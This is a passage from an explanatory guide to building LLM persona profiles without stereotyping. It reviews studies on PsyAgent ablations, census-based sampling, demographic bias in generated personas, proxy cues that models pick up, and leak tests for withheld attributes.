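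Meng and Chen average this over 1,000 target personalities. PsyAgent raised the average from 50.12 to 61.81 for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. For the three-billion-parameter version, the average rose only from 71.25 to 72.18, and the 95% intervals around the two scores overlap. Both models are small and far weaker than the ones most people now use.

The training data uses six levels for each trait, from 0 to 100 in steps of 20. If the test targets are spread evenly over the same levels, a model whose answers always put it at the 50th percentile would score 70, whatever persona it received. PsyAgent's better result is about two points higher, and 17 of the 20 models that Meng and Chen tested without PsyAgent scored below 70.

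The scoring program also needs a sex and an age, because it calculates percentiles by comparing a person with other people. Meng and Chen set these to male and 25 for every persona. This doesn't favour PsyAgent, since the setting is the same in every condition, but the program would rank the bookkeeper's answers against those of young men.

Meng and Chen removed parts of the three-billion-parameter system's prompt to find out which ones matter. They also replaced the life history with another persona's of almost exactly the same length, in case shorter prompts simply work less well.

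| Condition | ProfileAcc |
|---|---|
| PsyAgent with the full life history | 72.18 |
| Without cultural capital | 65.77 |
| Without educational trajectory | 65.12 |
| Without life experience | 64.20 |
| Without socioeconomic context | 57.87 |
| With another persona's life history | 55.73 |
| With no life history | 55.21 |
| Same model without PsyAgent | 71.25 |

The mismatched profile did about as badly as no profile, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Meng and Chen caution that another person's history may contradict the rest of the prompt, which means this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the content.

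The last row of the table matters most for deciding whether to write a life history. The model without PsyAgent did almost as well as the full system and 16 points better than PsyAgent with its life history removed. The ablation shows how much PsyAgent depends on a profile once it has one, but not that adding a profile to an ordinary model would help by about 17 points. Removing all four domains at once lowers the score by 17 points, while the reductions from removing them one at a time total almost 36. Either the domains carry much of the same information or the system performs worse after any change to its usual prompt.

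### What the tested prompts contained

The prompts printed in the paper's appendices make the results harder to interpret. The model first receives the five target scores and writes a first-person paragraph of 120 to 200 words that reflects them. That paragraph then goes into the system prompt as the persona, and the model answers the questionnaire. The printed prompts are nearly identical with and without PsyAgent, and neither has a field for schooling, life events, class or taste. The PsyAgent models were also fine-tuned, so the main comparison may reflect the training more than any life history. In a separate test, which isn't directly comparable, training alone raised the smaller model's score from 50.12 to 58.21.

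The ablation must have used a longer prompt, because removing the life history shortened it by an average of 229 tokens, or about ten for each of the 23 fields. The generator could write up to 512 tokens for a single domain, so the tested profiles must have been summaries or selections. The paper includes no example of them, so it is unclear whether they included a birthplace, a migration history or a class identity.

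Other tests did put the life history into the prompt, as part of a "persona card" that also held personality traits and norms for different settings. In one, raters compared dialogues for 30 invented personas in three situations, without knowing which dialogues came from PsyAgent. On a seven-point scale, the card raised the average rating for consistency from 4.07 to 4.91 and for fit with the persona's traits from 4.23 to 4.84. These are respectable gains, but the card added the life history, traits and norms together, so it is unclear how much the life history contributed.

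On PersonaGym, a benchmark with 200 personas, the card raised the average scores of four models by 0.02 to 0.08 points, and the smallest gain was indistinguishable from zero. One of the benchmark's five tasks concerns toxic replies, and scores on it were mixed. Even a clear improvement on that task would be weak evidence of reduced stereotyping, because a polite answer can still treat someone as a typical member of a group.

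All of these tests measure how well a model fits a personality or stays in character, and none measures stereotyping. Stereotyping might even raise a model's score on the questionnaire. If the generator makes anxious personas poor, and the tested model portrays poor people as anxious, its answers will match the target scores and its ProfileAcc will go up.

### Why socioeconomic context had the largest effect

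Removing socioeconomic context lowered the score by 14.31 points, nearly twice as much as removing any other domain. Meng and Chen take this to mean that a person's resources and background help the model calibrate personality and language. That is possible, since someone who grew up watching a parent hide unpaid bills may well have become careful, and a model could infer that trait from the detail about the bills.

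The effect could also come from links between class and personality that both models learned from the same kind of text. The generator would write an insecure, badly paid household to match a high neuroticism score, and the tested model would infer neuroticism from that household. Neither step would require knowledge of the individual. This would be stereotyping even if class and personality are somewhat correlated in real people.

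This domain may instead matter mainly because of its emotional wording, with class having little to do with it. The generator's instructions for the domain include a question about how the person felt about moving up or down in the world, and list pride, pressure, impostor syndrome, gratitude, anger and alienation as possibilities. A paragraph full of shame and worry reveals neuroticism directly, whatever the household earned.

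The ablation can't separate these explanations, because it removes details about money, class and feelings together. A better experiment would give the same five scores to a poor version and a wealthy version of each persona and keep the emotional language constant. If the poor versions came out more neurotic, the model would be linking class to personality. Comparing that gap with the gap in a human survey would show whether the model exaggerates the link.

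### Socioeconomic personas in a mathematics test

*Two-Faced Social Agents* (Suresh, 2025) used socioeconomic personas to avoid the misportrayal of protected groups that Wang and colleagues had documented. The 15 personas were American school students, five of low socioeconomic status, four of middle and six of high. Each had a name, a school year, hobbies, a school location, a history of test preparation, and parents with a stated income, education and occupation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, answered 16 questions about preferences, such as how much financial risk to take, and 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test.

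GPT-5 and Gemini answered every mathematics question correctly for every persona, including a girl who struggles with basic algebra. Claude made some mistakes, but its low-status personas did better than its high-status ones, answering 95.0% correctly compared with 91.1%. Real students showed the opposite pattern in 2007, when test-takers from families earning under $30,000 averaged 463 out of 800 and those from families earning over $100,000 averaged 556. Claude's reversal was not statistically significant with 15 personas, but it appeared again and was significant when Suresh used 45 personas and 54 questions. Suresh suggests that training against stereotypes may have led Claude to overcorrect, though the experiment didn't test this.

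The persona had almost no influence on how the models reasoned either. Suresh converted the explanations for correct answers into numerical representations of their meaning, and socioeconomic group accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in any model. A profile's education fields evidently don't limit what a model knows. The bookkeeper's eleven years without a certificate may affect how she talks about accountants, but they won't make her tax calculations worse.

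The preference questions gave the opposite result. Answers differed by socioeconomic group on risk, patience, choice of college, career priorities, buying a car and spending a windfall (similar to the earlier question about the bookkeeper's tax refund). They didn't differ significantly on emergency savings or student loans, though Claude's answers did in a larger set of 45 personas. The average effect was between 0.52 and 0.58 in the three models, and Suresh counts 0.5 as large on these measures. With only four to six personas in a group, chance can produce fairly big effects, so the result from the larger set is more convincing.

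Suresh treats these differences as a sign that the models can express a socioeconomic role when a question has no correct answer, but the differences might equally be class stereotypes. Suresh compared the mathematics scores with those of real students but had no human answers to the preference questions, and so could not tell whether real families differ as much.

The personas also didn't fully avoid protected identities. They had first names such as Marcus, Sofia and Aisha, and some came from immigrant families. In the larger set, Suresh describes six of the 15 low-status personas through migration, tribal background or learning English, but none of the high-status ones. If a model answered differently for the poorer students, it may have been responding to ethnicity as well as money. The experiment had no condition with demographic labels, so it doesn't show whether leaving the labels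 out reduced misportrayal.

### A shorter list for the budgeting app

The budgeting team needs only the fields that affect what a person can or must do with money, not all 23. Significant events and critical transitions qualify, as does network capital, since the app should work for someone with nobody to borrow from. The team should add income and how regular it is, savings, housing costs and people who depend on the user. It can leave out class identity, birthplace, interior decor and favourite media platforms, which would mostly elicit assumptions from the model about what kind of person the user is.

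It is harder to decide whether to include details that are relevant but also hint at a person's demographic group. Regular payments to relatives abroad, for example, greatly affect a budget but also suggest that the person or their parents migrated. Removing these payments from every profile would hide a real group of users from the designers. It would be better to keep them in some profiles and vary everything else, so that the people who send money abroad include a well-paid engineer and a retired teacher as well as someone in the bookkeeper's position.

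## Writing the profiles without importing the generator's bias

Once a team has chosen its fields, it has to decide what each one will say about each person. Someone could write the bookkeeper's profile by hand, but a survey simulation or a training corpus needs thousands of people, so a program usually fills in the fields. The program can have a language model invent the whole life, or it can draw the facts from survey or census tables and have a model write only the prose. It can also draw every field independently, so that a person's job, for example, has no connection to where they grew up.

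Bias introduced while writing the profiles is hard to notice later. The model that answers as the persona takes the profile as given, so a stereotype in the profile looks like a fact about one person's life.

### One field, three procedures

Suppose half of a population had parents who owned their home and half had parents who rented, and that 40% of the owners' children and 20% of the renters' children have a degree. A model that associates family wealth with education might give degrees to 70% and 10% instead. A program that draws degrees independently of parents' housing would use the overall rate, 30%, for everyone.

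| Procedure | Owners' children with a degree | Renters' children with a degree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| A model writes the whole life | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Facts drawn from a table of degrees by parents' housing | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Fields drawn independently | 30% | 30% | none |

Independent sampling removes the model's exaggeration, but it also removes a real difference of 20 points. Its error is still smaller when measured by the number of profiles that would have to change to restore the true rates. In a batch of 1,000, that number is 100 for independently drawn profiles and 200 for model-written ones.

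The errors are different for graduates whose parents rented. These graduates may have student loans and no family money to fall back on. They are a third of real graduates, an eighth of the model-written ones and half of the independently drawn ones. The budgeting team might welcome the extra cases from independent drawing, because it is looking for problems it has overlooked. But either procedure would give wrong results in a survey of how graduates feel about debt.

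The same arithmetic applies if the two halves are ethnic groups that a team keeps in its records but leaves out of the profiles.

### When a model invents the life

Language models both exaggerate and erase differences between demographic groups. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to write profiles of people, giving only a gender, a race or an age group, and compared the results with American statistics. GPT-4o-mini made 98% of its Asian profiles Buddhist and all of its White, Black and Hispanic profiles Christian. Llama 3.1 70B made all of its Baby Boomers conservative, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 90% of them conservative, and Command R+ 78%. But GPT-4o-mini, Claude and Llama made at least 92% of the profiles in every racial group liberal, erasing real political differences between those groups.

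Replacing the label with a name changed the stereotype without removing it. When the prompt gave typically White names, GPT-4o-mini made 80% of the people Jewish and 4% Christian. Most of these percentages come from 50 profiles each, and newer models have replaced all four models, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

The pattern extends beyond sensitive attributes. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes Nemotron-Personas, a large public collection from NVIDIA, and reports that a language model on its own failed to reproduce even the age distribution of the American population. It also failed to reproduce how education varies by location and sex, the kind of relationship in the example above.

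### Lives inferred from personality scores

PsyAgent's generator has even less to work from, because it invents a background to fit a set of Big Five scores. *The Personality Trap* tested a similar procedure with a different questionnaire, whose 24 yes-or-no questions measure extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism and the tendency to give self-flattering answers. Psychoticism was the psychologist Hans Eysenck's term for a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour.

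GPT-4o first filled in 826 questionnaires while simulating a group of Spanish students. Five models from 2023 and 2024 then read each set of answers and described a person to match, with an age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, job, political leaning and location. Of the people GPT-4o described, 99% were white. One of the two Llama models produced only white heterosexual men. Repeating the procedure gave almost the same percentages each time, so these were stable tendencies of the models.

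Next, the researchers changed the answers to give everyone the highest possible psychoticism score and left the other traits alone. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o's output and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. It stayed below 1% for GPT-3.5 and both Llama models. The researchers knew of no study linking psychoticism to being LGBTQ+ and warned that the association could make a minority look pathological.

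The questionnaire's wording may explain part of the jump. The models received the individual answers, and those that maximise psychoticism include agreeing that marriage is old-fashioned and preferring to go one's own way rather than follow rules. A model could associate those statements with being non-binary without linking psychoticism itself to being non-binary. PsyAgent gives its generator percentile scores, which contain no such statements, so the generator might not make this association.

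The experiment also shows that generated personas can exaggerate a real difference. Women score higher than men on neuroticism on average, but when the researchers maximised neuroticism, the share of men among Claude's personas fell from 9% to 0.3%.

Any profile inferred from personality scores has the same weakness, even if it contains no labels. Many different lives fit the same scores, so the generator chooses among them using the associations it learned. In the experiment, people with high psychoticism were also more likely to be given creative and writing jobs and homes in cities in the American West and South. In the output of Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to the model that generates PsyAgent's profiles, the share of atheists rose from 2% to 80%. A life history could reproduce these associations without naming a group, by including the job, the city and a break with the family's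 church.

Personality tests like the ones used for PsyAgent won't reveal this problem. When the personas retook the questionnaire, most of their scores stayed close to the originals. GPT-4o's personas averaged 2.16 out of 6 for extraversion, compared with 2.26 in the original answers.

The size of the effect in PsyAgent is unknown. Maximum psychoticism for everyone is an extreme setting, and the experiment had no human questionnaires to show how personality and demographics are related in real people. Nemotron-Personas avoids this risk by taking a person's circumstances from census data and their personality from a separate set of descriptions, so no model has to infer a person's schooling from how anxious they are.

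### Drawing the facts from tables

Nemotron-Personas draws a person's basic facts from a statistical model fitted to US Census Bureau tables and name-frequency data. A language model then writes the description in two stages. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) likewise draws a "skeleton" of age, gender, education, occupation, location and income from census data, and a language model then adds the detail.

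This only works if the draw preserves the relationships between fields. Published tables usually cover only two or three attributes at a time, such as education by age or citizenship by sex. *Animarium* (Degli Esposti, 2026) uses the maximum-entropy distribution, which matches every published table while assuming as little as possible about anything the tables leave out. The method produced 1.8 million synthetic residents of eleven Italian municipalities. Education has to be part of this joint calculation because it depends on both age and citizenship. Drawing it separately would give too many degrees to elderly people, who grew up when few Italians went to university. The joint calculation also rules out impossible combinations of age and education.

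Fixed rules then add each resident's name, exact type of degree or diploma, sector of work and biography. Degli Esposti states that none of these details are real and that they add no information. Using rules makes the biographies duller than a language model's would be, but it prevents a model from making a resident poorer, prouder or more religious than the record implies.

Degli Esposti also has a useful test for whether a program can draw a field separately. Let *X* be the field and *S* something already known about the person. The test compares the distribution of *X* among people with that characteristic to its distribution in the whole population:

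$$d(S) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x \mid S) - P(x)|$$

The result, *d*, is the share of people who would get the wrong value if the program ignored *S*. In the example, 40% of the owners' children have a degree, compared with 30% overall, so *d* is 0.1 and one in ten of their profiles would be wrong. If *d* is close to zero for everything known about the person, drawing the field separately does little harm. The program should take *S* into account when *d* is large.

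### What the model adds to the facts

Census facts at the start of a profile don't guarantee an unbiased profile at the end. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, compared four kinds of persona, each with more model-written content than the last:

- Census only: age, sex, race and state, with no model involved.
- Objective details: a model adds facts such as income, education and occupation, chosen from fixed categories.
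- Subjective details: the model also adds open-ended attributes, such as political affiliation and leisure preferences.
- Free description: the model receives the census facts and writes whatever it likes about the person.

The researchers generated about a million personas with six open models, starting from 1,000 sets of census facts for each American state. They then had models vote as these personas in simulated presidential elections and answer 500 opinion survey questions.

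The census-only personas came closest to real election results. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and simulated their votes, each addition of generated detail moved the vote further left, until the Democratic candidate won every state in the simulated 2024 election. The Republican actually won 31 states. The simulated 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted left, even though the models' training data probably included those results.

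Opinions also shifted outside politics. As models wrote more of the persona, the simulated public increasingly preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper ordinary one, humanities degrees to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. There were no human answers to compare these with, so the shifts show only that the writing procedure changes the result. On the survey questions, which people had also answered, the match between simulated and human answers varied with the kind of persona too.

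The writing became more positive and more subjective at each step. Descriptions of Floridians were full of words like "love", "proud", "family" and "community", but lacked words for hardship. Li and colleagues think this tone helps explain the drift in opinions. That seems plausible, since a person who is proud of a diverse community sounds more liberal than one whose profile leaves this out. But the experiment didn't separate tone from content. Li and colleagues also prompted the models for a "specific, realistic, and diverse" persona, and the request for diversity may have influenced the writing.

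The drift appeared across combinations of writing and answering models, so changing the answering model does not reliably remove it. Its direction can vary, however. Yi-34B, a Chinese model tested separately, leaned strongly to the right.

The free descriptions started from accurate census facts, as Nemotron-Personas does, but four facts leave the model to invent almost everything else, including how a person earns a living and what worries them. A sampled core therefore protects only the fields it covers. A generator biased toward positive details would omit facts like the bookkeeper's two months of savings and her mother's stroke, so a team that needs such details should sample them as facts rather than rely on the model to include them.

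### Bias in the prose itself

Even when the facts are fixed, the wording can distort them. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) had models summarise real people's accounts of their lives. The summaries were more positive than the people had been about their own experiences, and they underplayed painful events. They emphasised work for Black women and leisure for White women. They were also much less likely to identify self-awareness as something Black men valued. Larger models did not necessarily do better.

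The stories also sound alike. *Synonymix* (2026) reports that its generated life stories had different facts but all shared the same structure and style, with a fluorescent lamp and kitchen floor recurring. Sampling less likely versions of each story didn't help. Although this repetition is different from stereotyping, it may contribute to flattening if the answering model picks up the shared tone.

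Stating a person's race makes the prose considerably worse. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 756 self-descriptions from 126 Americans, who answered questions about their values, skills, average day and similar topics. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while playing 1,512 personas matched to those people. Some prompts gave only the person's race. The most detailed prompts also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

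With White personas as the baseline, the marked words for Hispanic personas included "abuela", "salsa", "arroz" and "heritage". For real Hispanic people, they included "technical", "science", "god" and "design". The Hispanic personas were also more cheerful, with an average sentiment of 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.48 for the real people.

Hispanic participants wrote the most varied answers of any group, scoring 1.97 on a measure of how much answers differ in meaning. When the models were given only the person's race, Hispanic personas scored 1.19, while White personas scored 1.68, much closer to the 1.92 of White participants.

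The comparison is somewhat unfair because the prompts stated the person's race, while the survey introduction only asked people how they express their identities. Someone told to write "as a Hispanic woman" will probably mention being Hispanic more often than a Hispanic woman describing her day. But the model that writes a profile is also told the person's race when a program draws "Hispanic" from a census table and passes it on. Adding more facts did not solve the problem, since Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that race remained the main theme even with the fullest prompts.

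A team can avoid this by using race when it samples the other facts, so that the relationships between them stay accurate, and then withholding race from the model that writes the prose. For the bookkeeper, the model would receive the night school, the rent and the two languages, but not the word "Hispanic". The model might still infer her ethnicity from the languages and write accordingly, so it is worth comparing the finished text with the list of facts and deleting anything the model added.

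### Drawing fields independently

Doan and colleagues began drawing occupation independently of region after seeing too many Swiss watchmakers and too many agricultural workers in Eastern Europe and Asia. Their program picks from 575 occupations and 599 regions in 177 countries, and they instruct the model to keep the occupation even if the region is famous for something else. They also tell the model that a verbal habit is a stereotype if most people from the persona's region would share it.

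Doan and colleagues made some fields depend on others. They tied a persona's skill with digital technology to its sector of work, since a software engineer who struggles with email would be implausible. They also asked for an education that fits the persona's age and job.

This seems a sensible tradeoff for training data, where the aim is variety in how users write. The designers say the personas aren't meant to represent how real groups communicate. But the procedure removes real economic differences along with the clichés. Before any filtering, a Swiss persona is as likely as an Ethiopian one to be a farmer. A development agency that surveyed these personas about drought insurance would get a badly distorted picture of who needs it.

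Independent sampling also produces more people whose traits rarely occur together, and models may not portray them faithfully. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested this with personas that combined a group with an opinion, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. The study used survey data to find opinions that were unusually common or uncommon in each group. Seven models wrote statements in character, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the opinion in the prompt. Its judgements agreed closely with human ones.

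The models expressed the assigned opinion less often when it was uncommon for the group, by an average of 9.7 percentage points. The gap was widest for political groups, where the success rate fell from 92.5% to 75.9%, and narrowest for gender, where it fell from 82.8% to 78.1%. In some of the failures, the model expressed the group's stereotypical view although the prompt stated the opposite. The models date from 2023, and the best of them, GPT-3.5, had no trouble with the unusual gender combinations, so current models may do better. The test also paired labels with opinions, and a clash between two facts in a life history may be easier to portray.

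A team should keep profiles that combine traits in unusual ways. Liu and colleagues calculated that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. Profiles drawn from accurate tables will therefore include many such people, while a model inventing whole lives will tend to leave them out. A team that draws a well-paid engineer who sends money abroad should check that the engineer doesn't start to sound poor when the model answers in that persona.

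### Why filtering single profiles isn't enough

Doan and colleagues also had another model screen every profile for coherence, plausibility, realism and stereotyping. It kept about 95.5% of 795,743 candidates and flagged 0.2% for more than trivial stereotyping. A further check for near-duplicates and overrepresented types left 743,010 profiles.

The low rate of flagged profiles is encouraging, but screening profiles one at a time can't detect the original problem. Any one Swiss watchmaker is plausible, and the stereotype shows only in how many there are. In the example at the start of this section, each of the 350 graduates whose parents owned a home would pass such a screen, although there should be only 200. Even after screening, the collection remained younger, better educated and more comfortable with technology than the general population.

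To find these errors, the team has to count across the whole batch. It can tabulate pairs of fields, such as degree by parents' housing or occupation by region, and compare the results with official statistics. It should repeat the count on the finished prose, because the model may have changed or added facts while writing.

Official tables contain little information about people's tastes, worries or feelings about money. For 23 questions on attitudes and health, Degli Esposti copies the complete set of answers from one real survey respondent to between 25 and 84 synthetic people with similar demographics. This keeps the answers consistent with one another without having a model invent them, but part of each synthetic person then comes from a real one.

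## Checking whether a profile still signals a demographic group

The bookkeeper's profile can still hint that she is Hispanic even if the model that writes it is never given that word. The hints include her two languages, her church choir and a childhood spent following construction jobs. A team needs to find out whether readers can guess the group from these details and, separately, whether the details affect the persona's answers.

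### Why the information can survive

Leaving demographic labels out of profiles resembles an older approach to automated decisions called fairness through unawareness, which tries to prevent discrimination by withholding those labels from the software. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, considers this generally insufficient because other details can carry the same information. For example, a bank's software that never receives anyone's race could still discriminate by race if it receives their locations.

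*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls information that can substitute for a group label a redundant encoding. In its Facebook example, deleting the fields for a gay man's sex and the sex he is interested in would almost certainly not hide his sexuality. An informal study had found that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends predicted his own. After months or years of online activity, membership of a group may be "embedded holographically in the history", and this encoding can lead to discrimination even if nobody knows it exists.

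Putting the label back and seeing whether the answers change can be a misleading check. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), which concerns software for child welfare decisions, explains the problem with a similar check, which is that a label may add nothing to a prediction because the other details already convey it. If adding "Hispanic" to the bookkeeper's profile leaves the answers unchanged, her ethnicity may not affect them, or the model may have inferred it already.

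Redundant encodings can also be weaker than the theory suggests. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng used the health records of more than 7.7 million patients to predict race and ethnicity. Once the predictions used names and locations, the rest of the record added little, and the predictions still contained many errors. This suggests checking a profile first for names and locations, which the bookkeeper's profile doesn't contain. It doesn't show that the rest of a health record reveals little on its own.

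### How weak cues combine

As explained earlier, cues that are independent within each group multiply the odds. The multiplier for each cue is its likelihood ratio, which is how common the detail is inside the group divided by how common it is outside:

$$\frac{P(G \mid c_1, c_2, c_3)}{P(\text{not } G \mid c_1, c_2, c_3)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times r_1 \times r_2 \times r_3$$

Here *G* is membership in the group, the *c*'s are the cues, and the *r*'s are their likelihood ratios. Suppose 10% of the people in a batch of profiles are Hispanic, and the bookkeeper's three details have the invented ratios below.

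| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| She reads in two languages | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| She also sings in a church choir | 2 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Her family also followed construction jobs | 2.5 | 15 to 9 | 62.5% |

No single detail raises the probability that the bookkeeper is Hispanic above 25%. Even with all three, a reader who assumed the bookkeeper was Hispanic would be wrong for three in eight people with the same details.

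Real cues are seldom independent, and dependence can raise or lower the probability. Many people who read in two languages may come from immigrant families that go to church, whatever their ethnicity. If choir singing is equally common among Hispanic and other bilingual readers, the choir detail adds nothing to the language detail. The combined ratio is then 7.5 instead of 15, and the probability is 45%. But the non-Hispanic people who read in two languages may mostly be graduates whose parents rarely worked in construction. If that raises the ratio for the construction detail from 2.5 to 5, the probability becomes 77%. A team therefore has to test whole profiles instead of measuring each detail separately and multiplying the ratios.

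### What models infer from food and hobbies

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether language models pick up demographic cues in what a user writes. They built 14,000 conversations in which they controlled every word the user wrote. The user said hello, with or without stating an age, gender, race or income level, and then asked for advice in six rounds about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations used neutral topics, such as bread or watching movies, while others used topics from a list of 404 items associated with particular groups, such as miso soup for Asian people and beer for men.

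The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, all small and now dated. The researchers examined them with probes, simple classifiers that read an attribute from a network's internal activity. They trained the probes on introductions in which the user stated a group or gave no information, then applied them later in the conversation. They also asked questions whose answers depend on identity, such as a request for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture, and counted how often the answer named only the group the cues suggested.

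The table gives the results after six rounds with a user who never stated a race. The figures in brackets are for neutral conversations.

| Model | Asian cues: probe | Asian cues: answers | Hispanic cues: probe | Hispanic cues: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 98.8% (7.4%) | 0.2% (0%) | 89.0% (0%) | 1.1% (0%) |
| Llama | 24.6% (0%) | 25.8% (2.1%) | 53.8% (0%) | 34.3% (0%) |
| OLMo | 0% (0%) | 4.5% (2.9%) | 5.4% (0%) | 0.6% (0%) |

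The group was much easier to detect in Gemma's internal activity than in Llama's, but Gemma's answers hardly ever mentioned it. Part of that gap arises because the researchers searched only for the names of groups, so an answer about Lunar New Year without the word "Asian" didn't count. When the user asked "What is my race?", all three models almost never named the group, so asking directly would have missed everything in the table.

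The probe did not always classify users by the identity they stated. When a user told Gemma they were White and then discussed things associated with Asian people, the probe classified them as Asian 68% of the time and White 32%. With Llama, the probe's results matched most stated races more often, but when users said they were women and discussed things associated with men, it classified them as men 38.6% of the time. A team that adds a label to correct a model's inference therefore can't assume that the correction will last.

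The researchers then tried to correct the models by changing their internal activity. They multiplied the probe's weights for the user's stated group by a constant and added the result to the activity in ten of the model's layers. This made the stated group the model's most likely completion of a sentence about the user's identity in over 77% of conversations, and in all conversations for many groups. When the constant was too large, the answers broke down into repetitions of the group's name.

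The same method failed when the user had not stated a demographic group and the researchers steered the model towards "no information". The model generally named the stereotyped group even more often than before steering. With an unlabelled profile, the model needs to stay neutral in this way, so steering can't yet fix profiles that still signal a group.

These conversations are a severe test because every round contained a cue chosen for its association with a group. They also concern what a model assumes about its user, so the results may not apply to a persona the model adopts.

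### Other cues give other results

Results from a test with one kind of cue may do little to predict results with another. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* compared names, explicit statements and conversation histories. The names and statements appeared in either the system prompt or the user's message, and the histories were written by people or by a model. Seven models gave about 10.5 million responses on eight kinds of task, including medical questions, salary advice and moral disputes from Reddit. The eight tasks and three attributes (age, gender and race) made 24 combinations in which groups might receive different answers.

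Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations. Conversation histories written by people did so in nine, and names in the system prompt did so in one. The average results for different cues were still highly correlated (0.91 to 0.96), probably because the questions differed from one another far more than the personas did.

Which groups differed also depended on the cue. Human histories had an effect in nine combinations, but another cue produced exactly the same significant differences in only two of them. On two tasks, conversation histories and explicit statements produced opposite gaps between Black and White personas. The researchers conclude that models do not directly connect a person's conversation history, or even their name, with the matching label, and they recommend testing several cues before claiming that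 a model is biased.

The drop from 20 combinations to nine is mildly encouraging for the case against labels, because leaving the label unstated seems to reduce differences between groups without eliminating them. But none of the six cues was a life history. Life-history profiles may have a stronger effect because they are written to describe a person, unlike a conversation about holiday plans.

A profile can signal a demographic group through its style as well as its content. The same researchers report that a parallel study, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), found the strongest effects for dialect and explicit statements. A profile in which the bookkeeper tells her own story in a regional or ethnic dialect could therefore still signal her group without the label, a problem that plain second-person prose avoids.

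### A guessable group and a stereotyped answer

Gemma's results show that a model can register a group without mentioning it. Giorgi, Liu and colleagues found a similar result with names in *Modeling Human Subjectivity in LLMs Using Explicit and Implicit Human Factors* (2024). GPT-4o rated far more social media posts as offensive when told it was Black than when told it was White, but giving it a name typical of Black or White Americans made no significant difference. The model could presumably infer race from a name like Jermaine Washington, since the researchers chose names distinctive of one group.

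*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared conversations that differed only in a few cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or playground games, each followed by a request for five film recommendations. Cues associated with Black people and with children changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while cues associated with White people changed no model's recommendations. One explanation is that the models' default recommendations already suited a White user, which would fit the earlier finding that models without a persona rate texts most like White annotators do. If so, unchanged recommendations wouldn't show that a model treats everyone alike.

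The film results are also a reason for caution about the odds calculation, because several weak cues can make a group easy to guess without having an equally large effect on the answers. When a conversation contained cues for two attributes, such as race and age, the recommendations moved 28 to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects.

Answers can also differ between groups when the model can infer little about which group a user belongs to. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took real conversations from people who had reported their own demographics and added a final question, such as what salary to ask for. The significant gaps in recommended salary between the most different groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571, while recommendations could differ by $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic predicted the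 advice much better than the user's demographics did. Someone who had been discussing a job search got a different figure from someone who had been discussing travel, so group differences in advice can arise because groups differ somewhat in what they talk about.

If the model has the bookkeeper save her tax refund because her mother has had a stroke, it is using a fact about her life, even if caring for parents is more common in some groups than in others. It is stereotyping if it makes her save, pray or defer to her family because it infers that she is Hispanic. Telling the two apart requires changing the profile and then comparing the model's answers with those of real people.

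### Class

Most of this research concerns race, gender and age, but a life history describes class more openly than it describes any of these. Removing demographic labels does nothing to prevent stereotypes about class.

Rama and Airoldi (2025), in *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*, used Bourdieu's ideas about taste to look for class patterns in chatbot personas. They conducted 39 interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika, asking the chatbots to impersonate people in occupations such as humanities professor, computer scientist, hairdresser and construction worker. The characters' lifestyles and tastes varied regularly by class, though each chatbot's design also affected them. Real tastes differ by class too, so a regular pattern isn't necessarily a mistake. A qualitative study of this size can show that the pattern exists but not how far it exceeds the real one.

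Class seems to be only faintly visible in what people write to chatbots, whereas it is much easier to guess from a profile that gives someone's job, rent and savings. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) collected 6,482 prompts in a survey of 1,000 people in Britain and the United States, who placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder. Prompts from people near the bottom averaged 27 words, compared with 18 for those near the top, and used slightly more concrete language. A simple classifier that looked only at which words appeared scored 39 out of 100 at guessing the writer's class, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class.

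Models also link class with race. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, where models wrote profiles from a race or a name, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described 12% of Black people as lower-class, compared with 4% of White people and no one in the other groups. The gap is small, but the association might also work in reverse, making a model more likely to portray a person as Black when the profile mentions little savings.

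A guess about class will nearly always be right, so it is more useful to test whether the model adds tastes that the profile doesn't mention. The team could write a second bookkeeper who differs only in owning her home and having two years of savings, then ask both what they do on a free Saturday when neither has to spend any money. If one always watches television and the other always visits galleries, the model is probably inferring their tastes from their finances.

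### The leak test

A leak test checks whether a withheld attribute can be guessed more accurately with the profile than without it. The steps below extend the test to the model's answers.

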